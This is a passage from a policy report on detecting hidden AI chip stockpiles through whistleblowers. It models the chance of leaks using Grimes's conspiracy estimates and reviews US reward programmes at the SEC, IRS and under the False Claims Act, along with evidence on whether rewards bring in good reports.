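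| Electrician | The power supply going into the building | Could tell that it suits a data centre, but not whether the owner declared it |
| Cooling technician | Server racks and the heat they give off | Would recognise a data centre, but not know whether the owner declared it |
| Repairer | Chip models, serial numbers and faults | Might suspect smuggling, but earns a living from the trade |
| AI engineer | Number and type of chips, size of the training run | Would know if the run broke a limit, but may work remotely and not know where the chips are |
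| Accountant | Invoices, rent, electricity bills, list of assets | Could compare what the owner bought with what it declared |
| Official | The declaration, and any order to leave a site out | Almost always |

A stockpile becomes illegal when its owner leaves it out of the declaration. The driver and the warehouse worker handle a product that is legal to own, and the clerk who files the declaration sees a believable number. Only someone who knows both the true count and the declared one can be sure of the violation. In a firm, that might be the accountant, the site manager and a few directors. However, the driver knows where the boxes went, which the accountant may not.

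Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to help people who have merely seen chips recognize a violation and report it. Employees could confidentially view some of their employer's claims to the verifier, so an electrician could check whether a building had been declared. They could also meet the verifier's staff regularly in person, which would make it harder for an employer to cut off contact. Both measures need the cooperation of the inspected party. The verifier also can't arrange to meet employees it doesn't know about, and a government would be very unlikely to disclose the staff of a secret site.

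Evading other forms of inspection can increase the number of people who know. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data centre underwater to avoid satellites. Few companies have experience of such work, so the state may have to hire one of them and trust its staff. If a state altered a chip's design to defeat monitoring features, many people at the manufacturer would normally know. A specialist whom Baker and colleagues interviewed described several layers of approval, a paper trail and physical tests for anomalies. Splitting a cluster into many small sites would make it harder to see from above, but each site needs somebody to look after it. Storing boxed chips in a warehouse avoids nearly all of this extra work.

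### How many people build an AI model

To show how many people large AI projects involve, Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed for three published models. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, including 85 core contributors. Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, including 222 core contributors, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, including 712 core contributors.

These counts are only a rough guide to the number of people who would know about a hidden cluster. The three companies defined "contributor" differently, and their lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. The GPT-4 figure excludes Microsoft, which supplied the computing infrastructure. But a commercial developer also employs many people for work that a secret project would not need, such as preparing a model for millions of customers, and many contributors never need to know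 where the chips are. The lists can't be used to estimate how many people would know about chips in storage, which need no AI engineers.

### The chance of at least one report

Suppose that *N* people know about the stockpile, and that each has the same chance *p* per year of making a usable report, meaning one that reaches an authority able to act and contains enough detail to find the chips. Let *t* be the number of years the stockpile has existed.

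The chance that one person stays silent for one year is 1 − *p*. If people decide independently, the chance that all *N* stay silent for *t* years is that number multiplied by itself *N* × *t* times. The chance of at least one usable report is what remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*)

If 500 people know and each has a 0.14% chance (about one in 720) of reporting within a year, the chance of at least one report that year is 50%. The owner can therefore be exposed even if nearly everyone stays silent. If only 20 people know, each would need a yearly chance of about 3.4% to produce the same 50% chance of a report.

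People and years count equally in the formula, so 50 people who keep a secret for ten years are as likely to produce a report as 500 people who keep it for one. Long storage therefore carries some risk of a report even when few people know. The risk is lower when the chips are used only briefly. If 500 people worked on a hidden cluster for three months, the same *p* of 0.14% would give a 16% chance of a report before they finished. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in little more than a day, so a report could easily come too late.

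### Grimes's estimate from exposed secrets

The formula is useful only with a realistic value of *p*. David Robert Grimes, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, tried to estimate one from secrets that had come out. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that conspiracies as large as a faked moon landing could not last. He used three real cases:

- In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA staff and a duration of six years.
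- In 1972 Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left African-American men with syphilis untreated. Grimes counted 6,700 staff and 25 years, starting when penicillin had become an effective cure.
- In 1998 Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI laboratory. Grimes counted 500 staff and six years.

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the lowest *p* consistent with that. The results were about 4.1 in a million a year for PRISM, 4.2 in a million for Tuskegee and 245 in a million for the FBI laboratory. He used the lowest figure for his predictions, to err on the side of secrets lasting longer.

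With that figure, a group of about 2,500 could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure, and a group of about 1,250 could keep it for ten. Grimes took this as evidence against conspiracies involving hundreds of thousands of people. By the same estimate, a hidden chip stockpile could stay secret, because it would need far fewer than 1,250 people.

His formula adds one step to the simple one, treating the chance of at least one leak in a year as the average number of leaks a year. That number can never exceed one, so his model would give at most a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, however many people knew the secret. The two formulas nearly agree for small groups, but for 500 people and a *p* of 0.14%, his gives 39% instead of 50%.

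### The correction

The paper also contained an error. Three days after publication, a reader commenting on the journal's website as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that some of the curves fell over time, even though the probability that a secret has already come out cannot fall. Grimes had modelled groups that shrink as members die, and had applied the low leak rate of the final, smaller group to all the earlier years.

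*Correction* (Grimes, March 2016) fixed the original calculation by adding up the risk year by year. The results for groups of constant size, which his main conclusions relied on, did not change. For shrinking groups, the chance of exposure was higher than he had first calculated.

The corrected method matters for a stockpile because the number of people who know may grow, since staff who leave still know about it. Suppose a storage operation has 20 staff who know about it and replaces four of them each year. After five years, 40 people know, and together they have had 150 person-years to report, instead of 100 without turnover. At a *p* of 0.14%, this raises the five-year chance of a report from 13% to 19%, if those who leave remain as likely to report as those who stay.

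### How far to trust the estimate

There are only three cases, and one gives a *p* about 60 times higher than the others. Another commenter on the journal's website argued that nobody could draw a general value from them. The editor who handled the paper replied that three estimates were better than none.

The cases are also biased, because Grimes could only use secrets that had come out. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022), a philosophical critique, makes this a central objection. If nine similar programmes had stayed secret for every one like PRISM, the true *p* would be about a seventh of Grimes's figure. Nobody knows how many such programmes stayed secret, just as nobody knows how many hidden weapons programmes escaped discovery.

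Grimes acknowledged the bias but thought his other choices, particularly his large headcounts, more than made up for it. Most NSA employees probably knew nothing of PRISM. If 1,000 of them knew, the estimate of *p* rises thirtyfold, to about 0.012%. In the FBI case, counting only the 28 hair analysts whose work was in question, instead of all 500 laboratory staff, gives about 0.44%. Hagen also objects to the headcounts, because they should reflect how many people were in a position to find out, which has little to do with the size of the institution. The low figure of 4 in a million describes employees of a large agency, most of whom didn't know the secret, so applying it to a small group who all know about a stockpile probably underestimates how often they would report.

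M Dentith, another philosopher, noted that none of the three people who exposed these secrets had been a conspirator. Whitehurst had not taken part in the bad forensic work, and Buxtun had learned of the Tuskegee study through his job in the health service. Hagen answers that they were still insiders. For hidden chips, *N* should therefore include the people who run the stockpile and anyone who might come across it at work, such as an auditor or a visiting technician.

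The time to exposure also depended on how others responded. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored them. Buxtun went to the press because his managers did not take his concerns seriously. If the FBI had acted on Whitehurst's first letters, Grimes would have used a much shorter duration and estimated a higher *p*. His estimate therefore reflects both people's reluctance to report and institutions' failure to act on reports, and a good reporting channel might reduce both.

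### A warehouse and a running cluster

The table below applies the simple formula to two imaginary five-year operations, a warehouse and a running cluster. The assumed number of people who know that the chips are undeclared is 20 for the warehouse and 500 for the cluster. The figure of 500 is between the numbers of contributors to GPT-4 and Llama 3.

| Yearly chance that one person reports | Warehouse, 20 people | Running cluster, 500 people |
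|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest estimate) | 0.04% | 1% |
| 0.025% (Grimes's highest estimate) | 2.4% | 46% |
| 0.14% (even odds in one year with 500 people) | 13% | 97% |
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Depending on *p*, each person's yearly chance of reporting, the cluster is almost certain to stay secret or almost certain to be exposed. The warehouse would probably stay secret unless *p* approached 1%, about 40 times Grimes's highest estimate. Reporting schemes would therefore work least well against boxed chips, which satellites and power records also miss.

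### Loyal staff and shared silence

The formula treats everyone as equally likely to report, but an owner would choose staff who seem unlikely to do so. If only 10 of the 500 people in the cluster might report, each with a 7% chance in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is still about half. If the owner's vetting removes eight of the ten, that chance falls to about 13%, although 492 people still know. Baker and colleagues see a violator who uses only a small, well-vetted and closely watched group as the main threat to the method.

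The model also assumes that a person who has kept quiet for five years is as likely to report in the next year as in the first. Grimes calls the process "memoryless" in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), which restates the corrected version. In practice, those most inclined to speak may do so early, leaving a group more likely to stay silent.

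A greater difficulty is that people in the same organisation often keep quiet for the same reason. They may fear the same security service, earn the same high pay or believe the rival state is cheating too. The Jewish workshops in British-ruled Palestine kept their secret partly because nearly everyone involved supported the cause.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that such a shared reason keeps all 500 people silent, and a 40% chance that they decide independently with a *p* of 0.14%. The chance of a report within five years is then 39% instead of 97%. It cannot exceed 40%, however many people know or however many years pass.

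This changes what a verifier can conclude from hearing nothing. Suppose it starts with a 50% suspicion that a state has a hidden cluster, and five years pass without a report. Its suspicion should fall to about 3% if people decide independently whether to report, but only to 38% if there is a 60% chance of shared silence. A 38% suspicion would not reassure a rival deciding whether to keep its own chips under inspection.

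A frightening AI accident, a purge or the fall of a government could also make many people willing to report at the same time, and one person's report could encourage others. An average yearly chance of reporting would hide such moments, so a verifier would want a reporting channel to be open before they came.

### Work split into compartments

An owner can also limit what each person learns. One group of drivers might deliver chips to a warehouse and another collect them, and engineers might log in to a cluster without knowing which country it is in. Hagen applies this argument to Grimes's moon-landing example. Grimes assumed that all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its 1965 peak would have known of a hoax, while Hagen thinks only a few hundred might have needed to know.

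If only 40 of the 500 people at the cluster know that it is undeclared, the five-year chance of a report at a *p* of 0.14% falls from 97% to 24%. Wide publicity about the register would counter this, because a technician who knows that every large site must be listed has a reason to ask about the one where he works. A law requiring owners to display proof of registration at each site could also help. A cleaner or an electrician who noticed that the certificate was missing would then have as much evidence as an accountant who had seen the accounts. This works less well for boxed chips, since the owner can label them as something else.

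Compartments can lead to leaks, because people who do not know what they are hiding may mention it casually, send a server to an ordinary repair shop or post a photograph of the site online. Grimes's *p* includes these accidents as well as deliberate disclosures. A scheme that accepts reports from anyone could pick up some of them, but one limited to employees with proof of a violation would not.

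### AI doing the work of the staff

Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce the number of people needed to develop and run AI models, and so the number who might report. They wrote in 2025 that models were getting better at software engineering and AI research. With *p* at 0.14%, if automation cut the number of people who know about the cluster from 500 to 50, the chance of a report within a year would fall from 50% to about 7%.

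They expect some people to remain even if AI can do all the engineering. Organisations would still have leaders, somebody would have to build and maintain the data centres, and rules might require human oversight of the systems in use. This is more reassuring for hidden chips than for banned research, because the technicians who remain know where the hardware is, while engineers mainly know about the software. Automation would remove few potential whistleblowers from a warehouse, which needs few people anyway.

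Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A violator could remove this behaviour or never build it in, but the people who did this work could become whistleblowers. The benefit is limited, since one or two trusted specialists might be enough for the work, and an AI system on an isolated network could not contact anyone outside it. An AI system might also make false reports, which the verifier would have to sort from the true ones.

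### Two verdicts on the method

Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes as one of six layers of verification, alongside security features in chips, two kinds of external monitoring device, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They say that a full version of each layer could verify compliance on its own, but that the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. The calculations above support this caution, since plausible changes in those two factors move the chance of a report from near zero to near certainty. The paper's stronger arguments for whistleblower programmes are that they could reveal attempts to defeat the other layers, such as tampering with a monitoring device, and that they need no new technology.

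Scher and colleagues grade the methods in two tables, one for a government finding chips at home and the other for states checking each other. They call whistleblower programmes "somewhat useful" but unreliable for the first task, and "very useful" for the second. Both grades are the same for every cluster size from 16 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

A grade that stays the same for every stockpile size is hard to defend as a judgement about the chance of a report. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, and perhaps three people would know about them. Each would need a 21% chance of reporting in a year to give even odds of at least one report. At 100,000 chips, hundreds or thousands of people might know. The grades make more sense as a measure of how much a report would add to what the verifier can learn in other ways, since a foreign inspector has far fewer other sources than a government at home.

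Scher and colleagues grade whistleblowing higher between states than at home, but the shortage of other information is the only reason they give that explains the difference. Widespread fear of AI would motivate whistleblowers at home too, and an appeal to patriotic duty would help little if the leaders making it had ordered the concealment. Scher and colleagues add that even a carefully compartmentalised state project involves many people, but compartments are meant to keep most of those people from knowing enough to report.

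Their grades for interviews show the opposite pattern. They rate human intelligence and interviews as very useful domestically for clusters of 100 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful between states. Interviews and whistleblower programmes rely on the same workers. The grades may differ because a government can choose and coach the people whom foreign inspectors interview, whereas a whistleblower does not need its permission.

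A report from inside a state project would therefore be more valuable than one from inside a firm, but also less likely, because the informant would face greater risk. If 50 people knew the full truth about such a project, each would need about a 1.4% chance per year of reporting it for the odds of a report within a year to be even. That is more than 50 times the highest rate Grimes found, and all three of his cases were in the United States, where the press was free to publish what insiders revealed.

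## How securities and tax regulators pay informants

Regulators offer rewards to make people who know about a violation more likely to report it. Two US agencies publish regular figures on the results. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people who report securities fraud, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pays people who report unpaid tax. Both give the informant a share of the money they collect from the violator. Neither programme covers AI chips, but the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would copy the SEC's model for reports of chip smuggling.

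### From tip to payment at the SEC

Congress created the SEC's programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Informants submit tips through the SEC's website or on a paper form. The SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* says that people who have already told the press or another agency must still send their information to the SEC. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's refusal to pay a man who had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* reports that he gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way. Mordechai Vanunu would also have been ineligible under this rule, because he took his information to a newspaper.

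Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the official collection of US agency rules, people who first tell their employer or another US authority have 120 days to send the same information to the SEC. The SEC then treats it as if it had arrived on the date of the first report.

The informant must act voluntarily, which means coming forward before the SEC or certain other authorities ask about the matter. The information must also be original. The law firm MoloLamken's *What does it mean to provide “original information” as an SEC whistleblower?* lists three conditions:

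- It comes from the informant's own knowledge or analysis.
- The SEC does not already have it from someone else.
- It does not come only from a court or administrative hearing, a government report or the news.

Analysis of public records can qualify for a reward if it reveals something not generally known. An outsider who traced a smuggled server by its serial number, as Bloomberg did in Shanghai, could therefore claim one in principle.

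The SEC rewards only voluntary reports, and it does not count a report as voluntary if the informant already had a legal duty to make it to the agency. The treaty Clark and Sohn drafted combined a duty to report with rewards. If the authority under a similar treaty copied the SEC's rule, informants who had a duty to report would be ineligible for rewards.

Staff then investigate, which can take several years, according to *SEC Whistleblower Program*, a guide by Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. If the case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website. The informant has 90 days from that date to file a claim. An informant who misses the deadline loses the award, even if the tip was the key to the case. Informants may therefore have to watch the notices for several years after reporting.

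SEC staff first issue a preliminary decision, which the claimant can contest, and the commissioners then make the final decision. They refuse claims when the investigators never received the informant's information or did not use it. A claimant can appeal a refusal to a federal court within 30 days. The court cannot review the size of an award within the legal range.

An SEC award is 10 to 30% of the money collected, and several informants in one case share it. An informant can receive nothing if the SEC orders a violator to pay but collects no money. In September 2025 the SEC approved an award for someone who had explained complicated transactions and identified key witnesses. It made no payment because it had collected nothing from the violator, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Awards come from a fund financed by violators' sanctions, so they do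 not come out of the agency's budget.

### People the SEC will not pay

The SEC does not pay its own staff, their close relatives, employees of other regulators or the police, or anyone convicted of a crime connected with the case. Lawyers generally cannot claim for information that clients gave them in confidence. Directors, internal auditors and compliance officers face similar limits on claims for information they learn through their jobs, but they can usually claim 120 days after reporting the matter inside the company.

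Internal auditors could be among the few people who know both the true and the declared number of chips. A chip regulator that copied the 120-day wait might therefore receive its best evidence long after a hidden cluster had finished a banned training run.

The SEC also refuses to pay anyone who was an official or employee of a foreign government when they obtained the information. If a state hid a stockpile, this rule would exclude most of the people who knew about it. A programme meant to expose foreign governments would have to drop the exclusion and accept that some rivals would call the payments bribery.

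Taking part in the violation does not automatically disqualify an informant, although it can reduce the award. This matters for smuggling, where a broker or shipping clerk may know the most because they helped. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous claims, and it barred five people in the fiscal year ending in September 2025.

### Staying anonymous through a lawyer

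An informant can keep their name from the SEC until it is ready to pay, but only by hiring a lawyer. The informant signs the form and gives it to the lawyer, who checks the informant's identity, keeps the signed form and sends the SEC a version without the name. Investigators then send their questions to the lawyer. The SEC must learn the name before paying, to check that the person is eligible, but does not publish it. It may sometimes have to reveal the name earlier, for example to a defendant in a court case.

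Having a lawyer submit the report partly answers Rotblat's objection to anonymous reports, because investigators can ask follow-up questions through the lawyer, who has a professional reputation to protect. But a technician in a closed country would first have to find an American lawyer without the security services noticing.

### What raises or lowers the award share

Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that an informant should receive the full 30% of the money collected if it expects that award to be $5 million or less, which means collections of up to about $16.7 million. The presumption applies only if the informant has done nothing that would count against them, and the SEC can still pay less if they gave only limited help.

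In larger cases, the SEC pays a larger share when the information is more important and the informant gives more help. It can also raise the share if the violation is continuing or took place partly abroad, where investigators have more trouble gathering evidence, and if the informant used the company's own reporting system. In one fiscal 2025 case, informants shared about $12 million after meeting SEC staff many times.

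An informant's share falls if they delayed without good reason, took part in the misconduct or interfered with the company's reporting system. In fiscal 2025 the SEC cut eight awards for delay, four for involvement and none for interference. The penalty for delay would suit a chip register, because an owner could move the chips at any time. It could also discourage someone who took years to find the courage to report.

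### The IRS programme

The IRS has paid informants for much longer than the SEC, but its present programme dates from a law that Congress passed in December 2006. Informants apply for an award on Form 211, which they sign under penalty of perjury. Unlike the SEC, the IRS does not accept anonymous claims made through a lawyer, but it tries to keep the informant's name from the taxpayer.

The IRS must pay an informant 15 to 30% of the money it collects using the informant's information, provided that the case meets two thresholds. The tax, penalties and interest in dispute must exceed $2 million, and a taxpayer who is an individual must have had a gross income above $200,000 in at least one of the years concerned. The IRS can pay less than 15% if the information came mainly from public sources or if the informant planned the tax evasion. It pays nothing to an informant convicted of planning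 the evasion.

The IRS may choose to pay informants in smaller cases, but the law guarantees no minimum award, and the informant cannot appeal the decision to the Tax Court, a federal court for tax disputes. In larger cases, an informant has 30 days to appeal to that court. Since a 2022 appeals court ruling, however, the Tax Court cannot hear appeals from informants whose tips the IRS rejected without starting a case against the taxpayer.

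The IRS normally pays only after the taxpayer has used up every appeal and the time to claim a refund has run out, usually two years after the last payment of tax. Otherwise, it might pay an informant a share of money that it later had to return. Audits and court cases can take many years, and in the early 2020s the average wait in larger cases was about a decade. Under a similar rule for chips, a firm could delay an informant's payment by prolonging its appeals.

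### What the agencies have paid

The SEC figures in the table come from its fiscal 2025 report and the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). The IRS figures come from its *Whistleblower Office Annual Report 2024*, an IRS news release and *FY 2024 at the IRS Whistleblower Office*, a summary by TAF, a group that promotes whistleblower laws.

| | SEC, fiscal 2025 | SEC, fiscal 2026 | IRS, fiscal 2024 |
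|---|---|---|---|
| Tips (SEC) or award claims (IRS) | About 27,000 | About 26,000 | 14,926 |
| Awards | 48 people | 65 people | 105 awards |
| Sum awarded | Over $60 million | Over $158 million | $123.5 million |

The IRS collected $474.7 million in the cases for which it paid informants, so they received about 26% of the proceeds. The SEC did not give a matching total or an average delay in its 2025 report. If its awards were 10 to 30% of the money collected, the SEC had collected, or expected to collect, between $200 million and $600 million in the cases it rewarded that year.

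Tip counts are a poor measure of how many people come forward. Two individuals sent about 12,000 of the SEC's 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and the same two sent more than 14,000 the year before. Excluding their tips, the total rose from about 10,000 to 15,000. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reports lawyers' claims that AI is causing a surge of tips. If they are right, a chip authority would need enough staff to separate the useful reports from the rest.

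Annual award totals vary widely because a few large cases dominate. The SEC awarded about $600 million in fiscal 2023, including $279 million to one informant, and $255 million in 2024. One award of more than $50 million, issued in April according to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026), made up about a third of the 2026 total. The average award that year was $2.4 million, but most informants probably received much less.

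The SEC was also harder to predict in 2025 and 2026. It denied all 24 claims it decided in the first three months of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Payments then recovered. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, an article from a law firm that represents whistleblowers, still considers the agency stingier than it used to be, but sees strong support for the programme.

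A decline in enforcement may matter more in the long run. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, down from 784 in 2023. Under its chairman, Paul Atkins, it says it is choosing quality over quantity. It ordered violators to pay about $860 million in fiscal 2026, excluding sums that other proceedings had already covered. Even if informants had prompted every case and the SEC collected every dollar, awards at 30% would total $258 million, less than the largest single award in 2023. Awards follow cases by months or years, so the decline may not yet have reduced them.

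The IRS faces a similar problem. It has put Form 211 online, and in July 2026 it reported that submissions had reached unprecedented levels (IRS, 2026). But its enforcement declined in fiscal 2025 after it lost staff (Journal of Accountancy, *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*). More claims and fewer investigators would probably mean longer waits. An informant thinking of reporting hidden chips would have to judge whether the authority would still have the interest and staff to pursue the case several years later.

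### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act, which dates from the American Civil War, gives an informant more control. It covers people who cheat the federal government out of money, for example by billing it for work they never did. Violators owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The informant can sue the violator in the government's name and files the case in secret, so that the Justice Department can investigate and decide whether to take it over. If the department takes the case and wins, the informant usually receives 15 to 25% of the money recovered. If it declines, the informant can continue alone and receive 25 to 30%, although the department can still ask the court to dismiss the case. An informant whom officials ignore, as the FBI ignored Frederic Whitehurst, can still go to court. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled such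 suits unconstitutional because they let a private person exercise government power, although other courts had upheld them. Hiding chips does not usually take money from the government, so the Act would rarely apply to a stockpile unless Congress created a similar right to sue.

### The informant's decision

An informant who weighs the consequences would report if the expected gain exceeded the expected loss:

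*a* × *s* × *M* / (1 + *d*)^*T* + *V* > *L*

- *a* is the chance that the report leads to an award.
- *s* is the award share.
- *M* is the money that the authority collects.
- *d* is the yearly rate at which the informant discounts money received later.
- *T* is the number of years until payment.
- *V* is the value the informant places on other motives, such as conscience, fear of what the chips might do or anger at an employer. It can be negative for someone who would feel like a traitor.
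- *L* is the expected loss, meaning the harm from each danger, such as losing a job, going to prison or suffering violence, multiplied by its probability.

The IRS figures for fiscal 2024 provide an example. The agency collected an average of $4.5 million per award and paid 26% of it, or about $1.18 million. Dividing the 105 awards by the 14,926 new claims gives a success rate of 0.7%. This is only a rough guide, since the awards came from claims made years earlier and one informant's submission can produce several claims. With a ten-year wait and a discount rate of 5% a year, the expected reward is:

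0.007 × 0.26 × $4.5 million / 1.05^10 ≈ $5,000

Now suppose the informant is an engineer who earns $150,000 a year and has a 20% chance of losing her job and going a year without pay. Both numbers are assumptions, not agency figures. Her expected loss is $30,000, six times the expected reward, so she would report only if her other motives were worth at least $25,000 to her.

An engineer with strong evidence has a much better chance of winning an award than the average claimant. The $1.18 million award, ten years away, is worth about $720,000 to her today, so she would break even on money alone with a 4% chance of winning. If a lawyer took a third of the award and tax took 30% of the rest, she would need a 9% chance. In fiscal 2025, the SEC paid 48 people and turned down 275, a success rate of 15% among those who received a final decision. The chance is lower when someone first submits a tip,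 because people can claim an award only after a case has produced large sanctions.

At a 5% discount rate, a two-year wait reduces the value of an award by 9%, and a ten-year wait reduces it by 39%. Informants may also need money long before the award arrives, because the dangers to them begin as soon as an employer suspects something. Paying part of the award early would help, but the authority might not recover the money if the case failed.

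People who stay silent also risk a colleague reporting first. Their information may then no longer count as original, and they may face prosecution if they helped hide the chips. Anyone who suspects that others are about to report therefore has a reason to go first, which could weaken the shared silence that makes large projects hard to expose. However, the originality requirement may discourage a second witness who could confirm the first account.

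The yearly chance that someone in a group of insiders will report depends largely on how many of them think they would gain more than they would lose. In the example warehouse with 20 insiders, a reward would have to persuade roughly one in thirty such people to report each year for a 50% yearly chance of a report, even though the owner chose the staff for their loyalty.

If a private firm hid 10,000 H100s and the authority collected a fine equal to their $310 million price, the SEC's range would give the informant between $31 million and $93 million. Even with an 80% chance of receiving nothing and a five-year wait for payment, the lower award would be worth about $4.9 million today, more than most people earn in a career.

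A state that hides chips would not pay a fine to the authority that exposed it, so *M* would be zero, and so would a percentage award. Informants would also risk prison or death, and their families might too. The size of Szilard's fixed reward does not depend on what the violator pays, but somebody else would have to fund it.

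## Evidence on whether rewards bring in good reports

When a regulator pays an informant, the payment shows that the report was useful but not that the reward prompted it, since the informant might have come forward anyway. Researchers can also observe only the wrongdoing that came to light and the reports that people made, as Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) point out in *Motivating Whistleblowers*. To address these problems, economists compare industries, courts or firms with stronger and weaker rewards, or stage wrongdoing in a laboratory, though none of this work concerns AI chips.

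### Whether rewards bring more reports

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits that accused companies of misleading investors, and kept 216 after excluding smaller firms, foreign firms, dismissed suits, settlements under $3 million and some other cases. They then read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first brought the fraud to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, more than any other group, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC.

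Dyck and colleagues used the False Claims Act to test whether money encourages employees to report fraud. Healthcare firms get much of their income from the government, so their employees can often claim rewards under the Act, while employees in most other industries cannot. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those in other industries. Three informants in the sample had already collected rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. The researchers found no sign that employees in regulated industries were generally more likely to expose fraud, which is some evidence against the possibility that healthcare workers speak up more because regulators watch their industry closely.

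The 41% figure for healthcare rests on few cases. The sample contained 27 employee whistleblowers, and the published percentages imply that about seven of them worked in healthcare, which accounted for about 17 of the frauds in the sample. Three fewer healthcare whistleblowers would have cut the figure to 24%.

The comparison also covers only exposed frauds. Rewards may have led employees to report frauds that journalists or auditors would have found a little later, without increasing the total number exposed. This is less of a worry for boxed chips, because few outsiders could find them.

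Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, used a larger sample and a cleaner test. They studied 5,138 False Claims Act suits that whistleblowers filed between 1994 and 2012. Three appeals-court rulings in that period made suing more profitable in some parts of the country. One stopped the Justice Department from vetoing settlements in cases it had not joined. Another let informants recover more than they had asked for in their first complaint, and a third allowed penalties far larger than the damages. The researchers compared the change in courts bound by each ruling with the change in other courts over the same years.

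Courts under the new rulings received 6.9% more suits. An average court handled about 2.9 such suits a year, so the rulings brought it roughly one extra suit every five years. Suits did not fall in other courts, which suggests that informants were not simply choosing a friendlier place to file. The effect is small, but the rulings only improved an existing reward, so they do not show what happens when an authority offers one for the first time.

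Not all the results agree. Some US states have their own laws on fraud against public health programmes, and stronger incentives to sue under these laws seem to have lengthened cases without increasing their number.

The Justice Department recently started a reward programme for reports of price-fixing and other antitrust crimes. *Special Delivery DOJ and USPS Announce First-Ever Payday Under Cartel Whistleblower Program* (2026), an article by the law firm Jones Day, quotes Omeed Assefi, a senior antitrust official, who described a "frenzy of people coming forward" and a massive effect on the number of cases. His department runs the programme, so he is not a neutral judge, and a rush of tips can include many poor ones.

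A firm that hid chips in a country with working courts would be in much the same position as the firms in these studies, because the authority could fine it, pay the informant a share and protect the informant's job. But most people who handle hidden chips see only part of the violation, whereas a hospital billing clerk may see the whole fraud, both the treatment and the bill. A reward cannot make a driver report a stockpile that he takes for ordinary freight, unless it also prompts him to check what he is carrying. The studies are still less informative about a government's own stockpile, because none of them covers people whose employer controls the courts.

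### Whether the extra reports are worse

Critics expect rewards to attract greedy or vengeful people with weak evidence. In 2014, two British financial regulators opposed them and told Parliament there was no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of disclosures. Butler and colleagues call this claim incorrect.

Dyck and colleagues had already tested whether money encourages baseless accusations. If it did, healthcare should have had a larger share of frivolous suits than other industries, but its share was smaller. They defined frivolous suits as those dismissed or settled for under $3 million. The test is indirect, since it counts suits by shareholders, and a false report from an employee might never lead to one.

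Dey and colleagues could measure quality more directly. After the rulings that raised rewards, the Justice Department investigated the average suit for 36.5% longer. The share of suits it joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3%. The researchers read the longer investigations as a sign of better information, because officials can dismiss a baseless claim quickly. A backlog could also make investigations longer, but it would not explain why a larger share of suits succeeded. To check whether officials had simply become more active in those courts, the researchers looked at cases the department had brought without a whistleblower, where the changes were much smaller.

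Most suits still fail. Fewer than 30% in the sample ended in a settlement, and in a 2019 draft Dey and colleagues wrote that this raised the concern that rewards trigger many meritless allegations. In the published version, they still reported the low success rate but rejected the idea that rewards mainly produce bad suits. The findings are compatible because most suits can fail even when the extra ones that a larger reward brings are as good as the rest, or slightly better.

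Informants who sue under the False Claims Act usually need a lawyer, who earns a share of any award and so has a reason to turn away weak cases. Sending a tip to a regulator takes much less effort. In fiscal 2025, the SEC paid about one person for every 310 tips, excluding tips from the two individuals who sent thousands, though most of the payments were for tips from earlier years.

Such ratios also depend on how the agency behaves. WeMoral's *Should whistleblowers be rewarded for their information?*, a blog article, reports that the SEC refused about 67% of award claims in fiscal 2024 and about 83% in the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. The second figure is consistent with the SEC's numbers for the full year. The law offered the same reward percentages in both years, so the size of the reward cannot explain the change. The ratio would be more useful to a chip authority for planning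 staffing than for judging whether rewards work.

Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo, economists who have reviewed this literature several times, support rewards. Spagnolo also co-wrote some of the research they review. In *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards* (2021), they complain that many claims in the European debate, including some by important institutions, have no empirical backing or contradict independent research. Their short survey, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, calls the evidence "rather encouraging" on the information gained, deterrence and the cost of administration. In *A fresh look at whistleblower rewards*, they accept that local conditions probably contributed to the success of the US programmes. A country without large fines or lawyers who specialise in whistleblower cases might get worse results from the same law.

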